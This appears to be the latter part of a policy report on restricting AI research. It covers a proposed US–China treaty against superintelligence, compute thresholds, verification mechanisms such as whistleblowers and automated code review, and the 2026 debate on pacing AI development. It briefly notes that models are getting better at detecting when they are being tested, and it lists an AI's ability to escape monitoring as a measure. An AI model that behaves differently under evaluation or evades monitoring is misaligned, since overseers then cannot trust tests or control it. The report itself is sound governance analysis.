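| Iranian centrifuges | Yes | Disputed | Centrifuges and their parts | Yes | Largely observed until 2019 |
| Smallpox | No | Mostly | Virus stocks | Yes | Still in place, after a Soviet breach |
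| Asilomar | No | Not about weapons | Little | Yes | Replaced by safety rules |
| 2014 funding pause | Yes, over grant holders | Not about weapons | Little | Partly | Replaced by case-by-case review |

The broadest bans applied to Germany and Iraq, which could not refuse them. The governments that defeated these two countries were willing to sacrifice peaceful science there while continuing similar research themselves. Dual-use research can therefore be banned, but a ban also restricts peaceful work, and governments have rarely accepted that loss for themselves.

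States that were free to refuse a ban on research accepted one when they had little interest in the work or received something in return. Iran, for example, got relief from sanctions. The African and Central Asian governments accepted a ban that nobody could properly verify, which suggests that verification matters less when governments have little interest in the weapon. Libya's purchases and the Soviet work on smallpox show that it matters a great deal when a government wants the weapon.

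Equipment made restrictions easier to enforce in Germany, Iraq and Iran. It also helped define what was restricted, because officials could check whether a laboratory had a certain machine without having to work out what its scientists were thinking. The Iraqi ban was fairly clear even though it was extremely broad. The 2014 funding pause covered only three kinds of virus but still caused disputes, because it depended on what an experiment was likely to produce.

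The difficulty of predicting what research will lead to is still a good explanation for why there are no general bans on it. Nearly all of these restrictions dealt with weapons or techniques that already existed, and the effort to restrict research on mirror bacteria is a rare attempt to act earlier. The cost of inspection is a much weaker explanation, because Germany's institutes wrote most of the reports themselves and the checks in Iran cost very little compared with a war.

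Governments' wish to keep research for themselves is harder to overcome. None of these cases involved two well-matched rivals accepting a ban on research into a weapon that both wanted. The Baruch Plan came closest to proposing such a ban, and it failed even though its designers had thought carefully about inspection and intent. But there are only a few cases, and several of the conditions occurred together. Iraq was weak, was under heavy sanctions and had equipment that inspectors could find, so its experience cannot show which of these conditions would have been enough on its own.

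## Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence research

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, proposed a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop everyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers knew how to do so safely. The drafters fear that such a system would pursue goals of its own and cause human extinction. No government has yet accepted a ban of this kind, in which two well-matched rivals give up research that both are pursuing.

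Most other proposals for AI agreements would not restrict research. They would limit compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, or set conditions for releasing finished systems. But in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked governments to develop ways of slowing AI research, because AI systems were starting to do much of it.

### Why limits on compute may not be enough

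Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. The number of operations this takes is convenient to limit because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

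Better algorithms weaken such limits because they produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes C operations to train today would then take

C / 3ᵗ

after t years. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year, which would shorten the period to two years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

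Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another kind of AI might need far less compute than current methods. For these reasons, the proposal restricts research as well as chips, though it calls restricting research "normally a bad idea".

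Evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI company, supports their concern about algorithms. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated these figures and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some powerful models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

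These figures are a bigger problem for agreements that would start at 10²⁶ operations than for the draft, whose limit is a hundred times lower. They also leave out the experiments a company runs before training a model for release. A fairly cheap training run may depend on a lot of expensive research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

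The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that could make the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training a model across many scattered computers. It might also cover the design of better AI chips. It explicitly exempts safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars.

Restricted research would fall into two classes. Scientists could do "controlled" research under monitoring. Each country would have to outlaw and prevent "banned" research, with penalties that could include prison.

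The drafters expect verification to be easier because few people can do this research. Their estimates in Article IX range from a few thousand, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and chip company employee. They consider tens of thousands reasonable. Governments would gather intelligence, interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. The next article provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

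Inspectors would also examine the training runs that need approval, to check that developers were using only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had done banned research.

For most of this work, inspectors would have physical chips to monitor. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The drafters compare this with the INF Treaty's monitoring of factory gates and the IAEA's use of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These are good precedents for monitoring chips but much weaker ones for monitoring research, because the cameras and seals track nuclear material.

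The drafters acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement and that the United States would give up its technological lead by signing one. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, later wrote *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 mechanisms for verifying or encouraging compliance but does not decide which research a treaty should ban. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, would discourage violations without providing evidence of compliance.

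| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | AI research needs few chips and leaves few other physical traces |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Inspectors need proof that they are seeing all the relevant work |
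| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do | Chips that inspectors don't know about |
| Spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Security for algorithms and for models that can do AI research | Skilled state spies; no reliable way to put an upper limit on a model's abilities |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective way to find covert projects. He suggests modelling rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

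The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on how many people know about a project. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure within the year is 87 per cent for a project of 200 people and about 10 per cent for a project of ten. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Scher's ranking, but a defector exposed it only after 16 years, and a few years could be enough to make an AI agreement useless.

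Scher prefers automated checks for organisations that have declared themselves. An AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. It might report that a program contained a new training algorithm without showing them the program. This could protect secrets, as in a biological laboratory, but inspectors would need to know that the system was competent and secure and had seen all the relevant code.

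A second automated check would apply to inference, the use of a model after training. Software would examine users' requests and the model's answers for signs of banned research. AI companies already look for other kinds of misuse this way, so adding another category would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the software was monitoring every relevant chip would be much harder.

Scher also gives high priority to reviewing the methods used in large training runs. A covert team might invent an algorithm with only a few chips, but it would benefit from a large, monitored cluster to train a powerful model with that algorithm. Reviewers could stop the team from using the new method there. The review would not help if the team had enough secret chips to train the model as well.

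Some of the other mechanisms have problems familiar to arms control negotiators. Researchers could register their plans in advance, which might prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse, but reviewers would have to predict where the research would lead. Independent evaluators could test new models for unexplained improvements, but nobody can predict accurately how capable a given amount of compute and data should make a model. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Scher would treat a surprising result as a reason to investigate.

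Interviews, whistleblower programmes and signed employee statements could begin quickly, but verifying how chips are used would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure monitoring features for the chips would take two to five years, and governments would then have to install them.

Scher considers secret data centres the most serious gap. He estimates that outlawing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is most plausible for companies and academics, who would risk prosecution and lose investors. It is less plausible for a government running a secret project, which would have little to fear from its own courts.

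### Eight chips and sixteen chips

Barnett (2025), another of the drafters, studied how much compute it takes to invent a better algorithm. He catalogued 36 innovations used in two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and about half needed fewer than roughly 10²¹ operations in total.

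The draft agreement requires monitoring only above 16 H100s, so about half of these innovations would have fallen below the threshold. The times in the table are based on the drafters' assumption that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Operations | What the number represents | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Upper limit for about half of Barnett's innovations | About 18 hours |
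| 10²² | Training needs approval above this level | About a week |
| 10²⁴ | Training is illegal above this level | About two years |

The threshold of 16 chips restricts training well, because two years is a long time to wait for a single model, but it restricts research much less. In a year, 16 H100s could run about 500 experiments of 10²¹ operations each. A research team would use much of that compute on ideas that failed, but it would probably run out of good ideas before it ran out of compute.

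*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to think that small experiments are less useful than this suggests. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as models get larger, above all the transformer.

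Davidson illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new design might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times more efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times more efficient. A team with a few chips would see a 10 per cent improvement and might give up on the idea. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google described the opposite problem in a 2025 interview, saying that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

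The two studies are compatible because Barnett counted innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the innovations improved efficiency. The half of the innovations that needed little compute may have contributed far less than half of the progress. Barnett also found that the compute used for the more demanding innovations had doubled each year, so future ones may be easier to detect.

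But researchers may still discover an innovation in small experiments even if it is most useful at a large scale. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, each much slower than an H100, and it translated better than earlier systems. Controls on large clusters would have delayed the discovery of how much more transformers could do, but would not have prevented their invention.

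The drafters consider lowering the threshold to eight H100s, but about half of Barnett's innovations would still fall below it, and it would be harder to enforce. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies and universities could easily afford but most hobbyists could not. The draft therefore relies on whistleblowers, interviews and criminal law for small-scale research.

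### When AI systems do the research

All this assumes that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI has clearly made research faster, though not necessarily in proportion to the increase in code.

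It is harder to establish how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic with extensive access to the company's internal information. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential version of its report, concludes from the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI has already doubled the company's rate of progress. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" that level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Other governments would have trouble relying on such an assessment, even though METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

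Automation would weaken some of the methods that Scher ranks highest. An AI system can't defect, and a project that needs few people has few potential whistleblowers. Copying a model is also easier than training an experienced researcher, and the copies are harder to find. But inspectors can read everything an AI system writes without violating anyone's privacy, if they know where it is running.

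Once AI systems can do nearly all the work, compute may be the only scarce input left. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research labour includes work by both people and AI systems. If AI increases it tenfold and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times faster. A government would then have to cut research compute by about 94 per cent to return progress to its original rate. On these assumptions, limits on compute could offset automation only if they were very strict.

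Karthik Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. He attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent, and concludes that regulation should restrict research compute. Most earlier proposals would instead limit individual training runs.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving quickly if compute stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too, and software alone cannot produce runaway progress. If the model is right, an agreement could restrict much AI research by restricting chips.

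Davidson thinks that algorithms could keep improving rapidly. He accepts that companies overstate their progress when they test a new algorithm with more compute than they had when they invented it. But they train new models so often that the error may be small. In another invented example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it calculates a gain of 3.3 times. With compute held at the first year's level, the gain might have been 2.5 times. He wants companies to publish the data needed to calculate the real figures.

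### Agreements that leave research alone

Many specialists would prefer an agreement limited to large-scale AI. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered how states could oversee training and deployment that used thousands of advanced chips. A treaty might, for example, let a company release a powerful model widely only after evaluators had judged its risks to be manageable. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

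- security features built into the chips
- two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips
- three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes

If one verification method failed, another might still detect a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or needs thorough testing, and that any system would need safeguards against abuse. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also covers how countries that distrust one another could verify agreements on large-scale AI.

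Agreements to limit large-scale computing would be easier to verify than limits on research, because large data centres are easy to find and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could ask what a known machine was doing without having to decide whether a scientist's idea was dangerous. They could also repeat a sample of the declared calculations and compare the results. A university with a small computing cluster could continue its work as before.

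The main drawback is that algorithms would keep improving. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ after a little over four years, and 16 H100s could then reproduce it in about two years. An agreement on compute alone might therefore work for several years but not for decades. That could still help governments that wanted time to prepare, but it would help the drafters less, because they think the halt may have to last for decades.

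An agreement on deployment would leave out systems that a company used only internally. This is a serious omission if the main concern is AI that speeds up AI research, because a company could benefit from such a system without releasing it. Inspectors would at least need to see how companies used their own models.

### The 2026 debate about pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's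 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not a pause. They pointed out that no company or country would want to slow down alone. Their request is easier to agree to than a ban, partly because it leaves open who would use that ability and when.

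*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. It suggests that the United States could begin with its own companies. Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. This argument assumes that Chinese progress depends a good deal on American progress. If it does not, the United States would lose part of its lead.

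In September, Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, though without halting training or technical progress. The plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

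Evaluators inside a company can see much more than a satellite or an occasional inspector can. They might notice that the company had changed its research plans or was misreporting its use of AI. But they would be checking a company's promises in its own country. A foreign government would have to decide whether it trusted them or wanted to send its own evaluators, whom companies would be much less willing to admit.

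Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. In November, Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could better understand and monitor its models. Like the numerical limits scientists once proposed for lasers, this would replace an argument about definitions with a measurement.

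Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries tasks and developers' software rewards successful attempts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss. Their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A company that had to keep its loss above a limit might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which could introduce new safety risks.

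Anthropic instead favours a combination of measures, including a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and its role in developing new systems. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how much research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them and how the company divides its compute. Companies would find it harder to satisfy a combination of measures while ignoring its purpose, but they would also have more to disagree about, such as how much a person or an AI system contributed to a discovery.

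An advantage of pacing over a ban on particular subjects is that governments would not have to predict which line of research was dangerous. They could limit the total compute a company uses for research, or require a safety review before it gives AI systems a larger role. Researchers would still choose their own topics. However, a limit on total research compute would slow useful work along with dangerous work.

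### Objections and replies

Critics of research bans worry that governments would use them against their own citizens. Several of Scher's mechanisms, including software that monitors employees, sting operations and reviews before publication, would be useful to a repressive government. Scher warns that officials could use them to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate research. The draft's supporters reply that an uncontrolled race could give a handful of people far greater power, and that narrow rules and international oversight would limit abuse.

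The reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and concentrate power. Even they have reason to prefer the less intrusive mechanisms, because permanently monitoring tens of thousands of researchers gives a government much more new power than a secure telephone line for whistleblowers does. Some of the worst risks would arise in countries whose courts could not restrain the police, and international inspectors might have little influence there.

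A research ban could also stop work that makes AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that matter now. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, safety researchers need access to fairly advanced systems, and a long halt would eventually leave them studying outdated ones.

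The drafters would let companies continue to run existing models, so much safety research could go on. They also think developers are making models more capable much faster than anyone is learning to control them, so more time would help even if some experiments became impossible. The disagreement is partly about how much researchers can learn from today's models before they need better ones. It is also about method, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. A treaty would have to specify whether such work was banned, controlled or unrestricted.

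Neither the draft's broad categories nor Scher's list of mechanisms precisely separates general AI research from acceptable specialised research. A better method for analysing medical images, for example, might also improve a general-purpose model. American officials had similar trouble defining which virus experiments the 2014 funding pause covered.

The draft deals with this partly by approving known training methods instead of listing every dangerous one. An inspector would only need to check whether a large training run used an approved method. Like the UN Security Council's rules for nuclear research in Iraq, this is much clearer, but it would delay harmless new methods until officials approved them. It also works only for training that inspectors can see. Whether most small experiments were allowed would still depend on a general definition, which researchers would have to interpret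 for themselves under threat of prosecution.

The hardest objection to answer is that a country could break the ban in secret. It could then pull ahead of countries that obeyed, and its lead might be decisive if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. Supporters reply that no single check has to be perfect. A secret project would need chips, electricity and skilled people, and its leaders could not be sure that nobody would talk. It would also have trouble using large, monitored clusters to develop its discoveries.

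This reply is fairly strong while AI research depends on large experiments and scarce experts. It gets weaker as algorithms improve and AI systems replace the experts, which is why the drafters want an agreement soon. Scher and colleagues also want governments to stop anyone from training systems that could automate AI research, because controls would otherwise have to cover everyday use of models as well as their training. By autumn 2026, companies were already using such systems for a large share of their work.
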